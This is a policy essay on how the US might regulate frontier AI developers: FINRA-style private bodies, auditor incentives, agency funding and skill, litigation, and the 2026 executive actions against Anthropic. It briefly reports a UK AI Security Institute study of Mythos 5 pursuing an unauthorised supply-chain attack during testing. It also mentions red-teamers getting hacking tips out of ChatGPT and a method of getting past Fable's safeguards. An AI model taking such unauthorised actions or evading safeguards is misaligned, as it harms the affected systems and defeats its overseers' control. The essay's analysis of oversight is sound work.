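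Gadinis thinks AI companies have already built much of what a regulator would require. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of its technology since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that companies follow their own procedures, so outsiders have little reason to trust those procedures. Gadinis wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to verify that developers meet it.

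Gadinis takes accounting as his model. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. He calls the committee a club, and it stayed one for about 25 years, until the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, the standard-setters separated from the industry that funded them. They became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

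This design protects the standard-setters from a president fairly well, because the SEC is only one of several regulators in the group and none of them can order the board to change a rule. But the club reformed only because a regulator with real power refused to accept its work. A government that wanted weak AI standards could have recognised the club without requiring reform. The history also concerns the people who write the standards, not the auditors who apply them to a particular company. Those auditors are in a different position, especially if that company pays them.

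### The plan for a FINRA-style body

Two months earlier, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a single private body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and it can fine, suspend or expel them, but the SEC has to approve its rules.

Under the plan Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading AI companies would fund the body and that its board would include independent experts and members of the open-source community.

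Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. According to the report, which Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new body would answer to the SEC. In September, Gadinis described the Treasury's plan as a body that "reports to a Treasury official". The design may have changed over the summer, but Gadinis mentions the plan only in passing. The SEC version would be closer to existing law because, as Fortune notes, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But that power was designed for the securities business, and it was unclear what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies.

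The choice between a commission like the SEC and an office in the Treasury matters less for political trustworthiness now that the president can dismiss SEC commissioners as well as Treasury officials. A commission would still have to vote, which makes political pressure a little more visible.

### What the White House has adopted so far

On 29 September the president chose a much weaker measure, a voluntary accord that he signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding". Each company promised to adopt internal controls, have an external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it might make sense to turn these steps into law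 "over time". It is unclear whether the Treasury's plan is still under consideration.

In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, a presidential appointee, chairs the government task force that follows the companies' progress.

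Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This also weakens the audits. If a company promises to run one easy test and runs it, an auditor can truthfully report that the company kept its promise, even if the test was inadequate. Gadinis wants a common standard for this reason.

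According to an article in Lawfare, a body like FINRA differs from voluntary self-regulation in having legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The accord lacks the first two. Its defenders can reply that it was available immediately, whereas a compulsory scheme would probably need a law from Congress. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is meant to leave room for innovation, including in safety.

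### Can evaluators be neutral if developers pay them?

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three writers, two of whom held senior AI posts in government, compares industry-funded evaluators with credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and this arrangement damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. Developers currently decide which models outsiders may test, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator that annoys a developer may not be invited back.

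Honest auditors may also lose business to lenient ones. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a professional auditor, argues for rules that would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The writer would benefit from such rules, but auditors do have an incentive to be lenient.

Hadfield replies that a private regulator that cheats can lose its licence, and therefore all its clients. She thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, because the politicians who oversee public regulators need campaign money and the staff may hope for jobs in the industry.

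The threat of losing its licence does more to keep an auditor honest when the auditor has many clients. Suppose an auditor has four clients, each paying $10 million a year, and will lose any client whose model it fails. Failing a dangerous model costs it $10 million a year. Passing the model puts $40 million a year at risk, so a purely selfish auditor will pass it unless the chance of losing its licence is above one in four. With ten clients, the chance only has to be above one in ten. With one client, the threat adds nothing, because losing the licence costs no more than losing the client.

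Six companies signed the accord. If three auditors shared them equally, each would have two clients and would need to fear a 50% chance of losing its licence. Hadfield wants auditors to compete so that tests improve, but that competition would make this problem worse unless auditors also had many smaller clients. She does say that a regulatory market needs both enough business to support competition and rules against conflicts of interest.

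Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. They could all pay into a common fund for audits, and a lottery could assign the auditors. An auditor would then lose nothing by failing a model, and no official could send a friendly auditor to a favoured company.

Under the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, only neutral funders would pay for the standards that define a safe model, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. FINRA requires members of the public to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but the proposal notes a concern that the public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Ball suggests making the private bodies' staff sell their stock in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from the boards and limiting the percentage of staff they make up. These rules would make it harder to recruit experts, because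 many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

### How a president could steer a private body

A president can't dismiss a private auditor's staff, which makes it harder for him to order a false result. But he can pressure the public body that supervises the auditor. For example, the SEC could refuse to approve a rule disliked by a developer friendly to the president, or a licensing agency could threaten a private regulator that was about to fail that developer's model.

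Ball tries to limit this danger by giving his commission few powers. It could license private bodies, investigate them and withdraw their licences. It would have no broad power to write rules, and it could judge applicants only on their technical ability. However, one of the members he suggests is the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who works for the president.

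His rule that all of a certifier's clients lose protection together would have mixed effects under a partisan government. If a friend and an enemy of the president shared a certifier, withdrawing its licence to hurt the enemy would hurt the friend too. But the government would also hesitate to act against a lax certifier that had a friend among its clients. With so few developers, the president's friends and enemies might also use different certifiers, and the government could then target the one its enemies used.

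Making the private body more independent creates a constitutional problem. American courts generally expect a public agency to supervise private organisations that enforce federal law. The Cato Institute warns that Congress can't simply copy FINRA for AI, because a body that writes rules, investigates companies and punishes them raises several constitutional questions. It points to lawsuits over the private authority that Congress set up to regulate horse racing. Closer supervision by a federal agency makes an AI body more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but also easier for a president to control.

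Secrecy has a similar effect. Tests of a frontier model could reveal new ways to attack a country's computer networks, whereas FINRA's inspections don't produce military secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations writers fear that a testing body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies, or avoid dangerous subjects and leave the country to learn about them from an adversary. In the first case, officials who answer to the president would control what the public learned.

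### What is lost if victims can't sue

Protection from lawsuits makes all these weaknesses more serious. Suppose a developer friendly with the government hires a lax certifier, and the commission ignores it. A hospital harmed by the developer's model could normally still sue for ordinary negligence, but under Ball's legal protection it would have to prove gross negligence, and the developer could point to its certificate as evidence of care.

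Ball is willing to adjust the protection from lawsuits. It could end above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, so that victims could still sue over the worst disasters. Or courts could presume that a certified developer had been careful, but let victims prove otherwise. He expects some developers would then decline to join. The weaker protection still seems better where people distrust the government, because a victim could challenge a certificate that officials should never have allowed.

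The protection covers only tort claims, so a state attorney general could still sue a certified developer under consumer protection law. In its full form, Ball's framework would therefore block most private lawsuits over misuse, which need no official's permission, but still allow lawsuits that elected officials decide whether to bring.

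## Do agencies and courts have the skill to judge AI developers?

Supporters of all four positions assume that their preferred enforcer is competent. Those who favor a regulator expect its inspectors to understand the models, and those who favor lawsuits expect judges and juries to work out what went wrong with a model. Private auditors would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

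*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) compared legislatures, agencies and courts before any of today's models existed. Scherer, a practising lawyer, wanted legislatures to set the goals, because voters choose them and deciding how much risk to accept is a question of values. He wanted agencies to write the detailed rules, because they can employ specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone is hurt. He thought courts are best at working out what happened in a single case and who should pay. Rich companies can buy influence in all three, and he didn't try to determine where they buy the most.

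Parts of Scherer's argument are now out of date. He worried that AI research needed so little equipment, and could involve so many scattered people, that an agency might not notice it. The most capable models now come from a few companies with enormous data centres. He also expected that limits on the president's power to dismiss agency heads would shield agencies from politics, but the Supreme Court has since removed most of those limits.

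One of his doubts about agencies, that they can hire the experts they need, has held up well, though. When a technology is young, the few people who understand it can earn far more in industry, so a regulator struggles to hire them when it needs them most. How badly this hurts today's agencies depends on their staff, money, access to models, legal powers and speed.

### Staff and money

The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to use the president's preferred term for AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the unit's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab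 hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees, so the American centre probably has about 30.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the US centre's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, counting only the centre's regular $10 million. The British institute's budget comes to between $80 million and $90 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

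IFP, an American think tank, estimated how many people the US centre would need for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it, and checked the results against the UK institute and similar organisations. It assumed that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. By its estimate, doing every task would cost $84 million a year, and a minimal version with basic tests would cost $26 million. The centre has $15 million, less than a fifth of the full amount. If it spent all of that on technical staff, it could employ about 43 people and would have nothing left for computing.

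The centre was not growing in the autumn of 2026 either. *Careers at CAISSI*, which its parent institute, NIST, last updated on 30 September, describes six teams, including ones for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological risks, but none of the teams was hiring.

Frontier developers have far larger budgets. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, more than 450 times the American centre's current yearly funding, and the company has grown a great deal since. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered a new British government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the extra money for the AI Security Institute.

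Pay is probably the hardest of these problems to solve with a slightly bigger budget. The UK institute pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), almost exactly the salary IFP assumed for American staff. Many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". An agency can do good work with such people, but it can't count on keeping them. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that AI companies have lured staff away from independent evaluators with higher pay.

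People with expertise also tend to have ties to the industry. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Few conflict-of-interest rules require people to give up that much, and a government that insists on such rules will lose some good candidates.

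### What the testers have found

Small teams can still do useful work. By May 2026, the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do even when its safeguards would normally block it. The UK institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two totals aren't comparable, because one counts evaluations and the other counts models.

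A better test of skill is whether officials find problems that the developer missed. In the spring of 2026, the UK institute's red team, which simulates attacks on models, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then the newest version of ChatGPT, even though OpenAI has its own teams working on safeguards. The red team gives its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

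The American record looks thinner. Transformer notes that the safety documentation OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models lists several flaws found by the British and none found by the Americans. This count may understate the centre's work, since some of it is classified and people in Washington rate its technical staff highly. But outsiders can't check whether it does while the centre isn't publishing its assessments.

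Testing very capable models also requires the skill to contain them. In October 2026 the British AI Security Institute published a study of one of its own incidents, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain. A testing body without the staff to contain a model could cause the kind of accident that testing is meant to prevent.

### Access and legal powers

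Neither the American centre nor the British institute can make a developer hand over a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026. When the matter came up in Parliament, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. That test offers some reassurance about OpenAI, but not about Anthropic's model.

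Other governments can also obstruct an agency's testing. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Under that request, even highly skilled British testers could have had no new models to test before release. The institute also receives no information about how companies train their leading models.

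Nobody in Washington has to listen to the centre. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor part when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, even though it seems to have tested one of them days earlier.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a dangerous one off the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote AI or coordinate policy rather than test models.

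An American court belongs in the same comparison, because it has strong powers and no technical staff at all.

| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office | American civil court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | About 30 | About 100 | Over 125, not all testers | Generalist judges; each side hires experts |
| **Can it demand models and documents?** | No | No | Yes | Yes, once somebody sues |
| **Can it stop or punish a developer?** | No | No | Yes | Yes |

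### Speed

A good testing team can keep up with the technology. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

Writing rules takes much longer. Before a US federal agency can issue or change a rule, Scherer explains, it has to analyse the likely effects, get approval from a White House office, and invite public comment. By the time the rule applies, the product may have already done its damage or be obsolete. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, was worried that a reorganisation of the department responsible for the AI Security Institute would take a year to settle down. Twelve months in AI, he said, equals three generations of frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported.

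This difference is a reason to write the law so that officials can change the tests without changing the rule. For example, a statute could require developers to pass the agency's current tests for biological weapons, and the agency could replace those tests with each new generation of models. Under any government, updating the tests this quickly would require giving officials more discretion.

### Do agencies carry out the duties they already have?

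Legal powers help only if the agency uses them. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University measured how well the US government had followed its own laws on AI. They broke two executive orders and a 2020 statute into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that officials had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also checked whether up to 220 agencies had published the required list of their own uses of AI, and nearly half had not.

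Some requirements that couldn't be verified may have been met in private, so the true figure could be higher. The duties also concerned how the government uses and promotes AI, not how it oversees developers. But an agency can list its own software much more easily than it can judge another organization's frontier model, so the result is a reason to doubt that a new statute would produce a working regulator by itself.

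The Stanford study is now dated. IFP's cost estimate is the closest thing to an update, though it measures an agency's funding rather than what agencies have done. The two findings are consistent, because an office with less than a fifth of the money its assignments require will have to leave many of them undone.

### What a court can find out

Frazier and Shleifer both doubt that judges, who rely on the two sides' experts, are equipped for technical disputes. Scherer points out that judges in most places can call their own witnesses but rarely do. Jurors are not allowed to do their own research. An agency that doubts a company's account can run its own test, but a court has to choose between the accounts the two sides present.

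Courts have a great advantage in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Scherer calls it a powerful tool for finding out how a harmful product was designed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company in August 2024 over the books it had used to train its models. The evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The plaintiffs had obtained the sort of information about training that the UK institute, with its 100 staff, doesn't receive.

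Discovery is narrow, however. Lawyers look for the feature that caused the injury and the safeguard that would have prevented it, so a jury may learn a lot about one failure but little about how the model usually behaves. Scherer concludes that each case gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture of a technology. For instance, a hospital's lawsuit could show that a developer ignored a warning about hacking, without anyone in court asking whether the model also protects thousands of other hospitals.

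Scherer thinks courts are too hard on new technology, citing the legal writer Peter Huber's view that judges and juries overestimate unfamiliar dangers. Calo expects judges who like AI to be too easy on it. Both could be right about different judges. The outcome of a developer's case would then depend on which judge heard it, much as it did for the bankruptcy filers in the research Shleifer cites.

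Some judges are better prepared than others, but a skilled trial judge doesn't guarantee that a case will end in a skilled or quick decision. William Alsup, who presided over *Bartz*, had long written computer code. In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over Google's use of parts of the Java programming language, he told the lawyers that he had often written code like the nine lines they were arguing about. He ruled in 2012 that copyright didn't protect the parts of Java at issue. An appeals court reversed him two years later, and the Supreme Court decided for Google on a different ground in 2021, more than ten years after Oracle sued.

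### How long a court takes

AI companies have settled some cases quickly. *Bartz* settled about 13 months after the complaint, and Garcia's suit against Character.AI settled after about 15. Many agencies take longer than that to write a rule, but a settlement leaves the legal standard undecided.

A binding answer takes longer. Appeals follow the trial, and Scherer expects it to take years before even a single state's standard becomes clear. A ruling in one state also doesn't bind the courts of another. At Tarassenko's rate of three generations a year, a case that lasts three years ends with a judgment about a model nine generations old. The model's age matters little to the victim, who needs only to show what the old model did, but it matters much more to a developer that wants to know how much testing is enough for a new one.

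Strict liability would reduce the problem, but under negligence law the guidance will usually arrive too late to be of use.

### A reason to sue, or a reason to fund the agency?

People who prefer liability often cite the weakness of agencies. That weakness is a good reason to keep lawsuits available for now, but strengthening the agencies would cost too little to justify leaving them weak. Raising the centre's funding from $15 million to $84 million, which IFP notes is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, would cost an extra $69 million a year. If a $10 billion accident were the only danger, the increase would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that accident by 0.7 percentage points.

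A more skilled agency would also improve lawsuits against AI developers, because its published test results would give juries evidence from a source neither side had paid. Even people who prefer to rely mainly on liability should therefore want competent public testers.

Scherer's own proposal depended on them. He wanted a new agency to certify AI systems as safe. The makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers that stayed out would be strictly liable for any harm. This is close to Ball's later plan, except that a public agency would issue the certificates and staying out would be much more expensive. Under Scherer's plan, an agency with 30 staff that certified models it couldn't properly examine would be worse than no agency, because its certificates would weaken victims' claims and give the victims nothing in return.

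Many American politicians agree that the centre needs more money. Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the Republican head of the House science committee, supported amendments to raise the centre's funding and said the figure should perhaps be even higher. But a House budget rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million, less than the $27 million the White House requested for 2027 and less than IFP's minimal version would cost.

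More money will help if the agency is weak because Congress has been slow, though hiring will take time. It may not help if the people in charge don't want a strong tester, since they can waste a larger budget too. The White House removed one director of the centre four days into the job. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the White House's antipathy towards Anthropic, where he had worked. A government that treats experience at a company it dislikes as disloyalty will have trouble hiring anyone who understands frontier models. Private lawsuits then become more useful, because plaintiffs can hire the experts the government has driven away.

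### Is a skilled agency more dangerous when it is partisan?

A partisan regulator can do more damage if it is good at testing. The UK institute's results show why this is a particular problem for AI. If careful testing finds major gaps in every leading model, a skilled agency always has a true reason to refuse any of them, so a partisan head can choose which companies to refuse.

Suppose a quick test finds a serious flaw in two models out of ten, and a thorough test finds one in nine out of ten. If an agency head wants to block a model from a rival of the president's friends, the quick test has a 20% chance of producing an honest report that justifies the decision, and the thorough test has a 90% chance. The report would be accurate, and a judge who can't follow the technical argument will probably defer to it.

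The same skill makes favouritism harder. The thorough test will probably find a flaw in the friend's model too, and the agency's head must then hide the result or explain it away in front of the staff who produced it. An agency that never runs the test avoids this problem because it has no result to hide. Greater skill therefore mostly helps a partisan government punish a company and mostly hinders it from protecting one, as long as the agency has to run the same tests on every company and publish the results.

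Skilled agencies can also become hard to hold to account. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the AI Security Institute had answered its request for a meeting by proposing a date when Parliament would not be sitting. The incident was minor, but overseers depend more on an agency to explain its work when fewer people understand that work.

A partisan agency is dangerous mainly because it can block or punish. The UK institute can embarrass a company but can't fine it. A country that doubts its government could therefore pay for skilled testers now and put off the decision about blocking models until it has safeguards it trusts. The testers would still need a legal right to see the models, or a developer could turn them away, as Anthropic did in September.

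## How the US executive has used its power over AI companies

Whether a country can safely let officials block AI models depends partly on how they use wide discretion. In 2026, US officials used such discretion against AI companies. Because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, they relied on powers it had created for military purchasing and export control. Most of the severe actions were against Anthropic, which disagreed with the administration about regulation and supported Democratic candidates. To be impartial in Rothstein and Teorell's sense, officials had to consider only the facts that the purchasing and export control laws made relevant.

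### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its remaining restrictions on the use of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet defence needs, to obtain Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth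 announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

Hegseth formalized the designation of Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar risks. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found only one earlier public use of either law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

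The Pentagon's official reason was that it could not rely on Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations and had been hostile through the press.

A commander needs to know that a tool will work. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who considered the designation illegal, accept that a supplier can be a weak point if it is able to restrict its product during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon on similar grounds (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that it creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

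The rival explanation is that officials were punishing Anthropic for arguing with them in public. Judge Rita Lin accepted it on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying partly on technical evidence. Michael's memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, but Anthropic showed that it could not, and the government backed away from the claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

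Michael dated his memorandum 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to the country's defence. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

That email fits best with the Pentagon using the designation to force Anthropic to accept its terms. It is hard to explain if Michael thought Anthropic was a saboteur, and it also fits poorly with a pure grudge. Using the designation as leverage would still fail the test of impartiality, because neither law lists winning a contract negotiation as a reason to exclude a supplier. The Pentagon could have bought a different model instead.

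The day after the announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to a classified contract with the Pentagon that also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's limits were as strong as Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI's limits may only repeat existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. In that case, officials had a real reason to treat the two companies differently.

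### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Anthropic had to challenge the two legal grounds in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The appeals judges weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

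Their final rulings also differed. Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its authority under section 3252. She rejected only some claims, including one that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Lin's ruling against the wider ban remained in force, but Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

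Differences in the wording of the two laws explain part of the disagreement. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the 2018 law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority decided that manipulating a system need not involve bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deception and sabotage, and that openly enforcing a contract is neither. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

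The majority's reading gives officials wide discretion. Software suppliers commonly limit how customers may use their products. If enforcing such a limit makes a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could lawfully designate many of them as risks. A partisan secretary could then pick the ones he disliked, and the partisan head of a skilled testing agency could do much the same.

The judges also disagreed about what follows from Claude being a black box. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and suggested that this, along with the Pentagon's lack of trust, could justify the Pentagon's decision. Lin reasoned that every such model is a black box, so this couldn't explain why officials had singled out Anthropic. Lin's argument is stronger as evidence of motive,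 but a court that defers to the government on national security may never consider motive.

President Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and President Biden appointed Lin. Party doesn't fully explain how the judges ruled, though, because President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The judges had not decided whether to do so by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

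### From an order against licensing to a letter requiring a licence

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly made this voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The following week, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos model, with added safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company by letter to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. It couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off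 for everyone.

The letter required Anthropic to get a special licence to distribute the models anywhere in the world, according to The New York Times and Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. The Commerce Department thus imposed licensing on one company ten days after the president had disclaimed it. This didn't strictly break the executive order, because section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and the department was using a different power.

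The department didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets officials require a licence by letter, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the basis plausible but uncertain, because using a model over the internet may not count as an "export". In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

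The government said it acted for security reasons. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and had revealed a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

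The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Axios's sources say that Amazon went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved because large banks planned to use Mythos. Amazon also sells its own AI models, but it is a fairly credible source of bad news about Anthropic because it stands to lose money on its investment.

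Anthropic itself had also said the technology was dangerous. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of AI's risks to national security. Officials who believed him could reasonably have wanted to act before investigating.

Other evidence points to hostility. The government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

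Earlier statements by officials are also hard to reconcile with the security case. Hyperdimensional reports that Sacks played down Mythos in the spring by suggesting that Anthropic had a habit of raising false alarms. He then praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available, though he considered it about as capable as Mythos. Sacks went from treating Anthropic as too cautious in April to treating it as too reckless in June. New evidence of a flaw could justify that change, but a habit of finding fault with Anthropic could also explain it.

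The government soon withdrew the controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that officials let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to public release the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, too short for a court to rule on whether they were legal.

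People with no part in the dispute also lost access. The European Union had negotiated for access to Mythos for weeks, received an offer in early June, and lost it within days.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also changed its plans and, in late June, released its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly because the government had asked it to over security concerns. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, while Chatham House calls it a request.

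OpenAI had better relations with the administration and still had to wait, which is the best evidence that officials worried about powerful hacking tools in general and not just about Anthropic. But the two companies weren't treated equally, since OpenAI held back a product before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that people were already using. Restricting a second company also made the first restriction look less like a grudge, and officials may have been aware of that.

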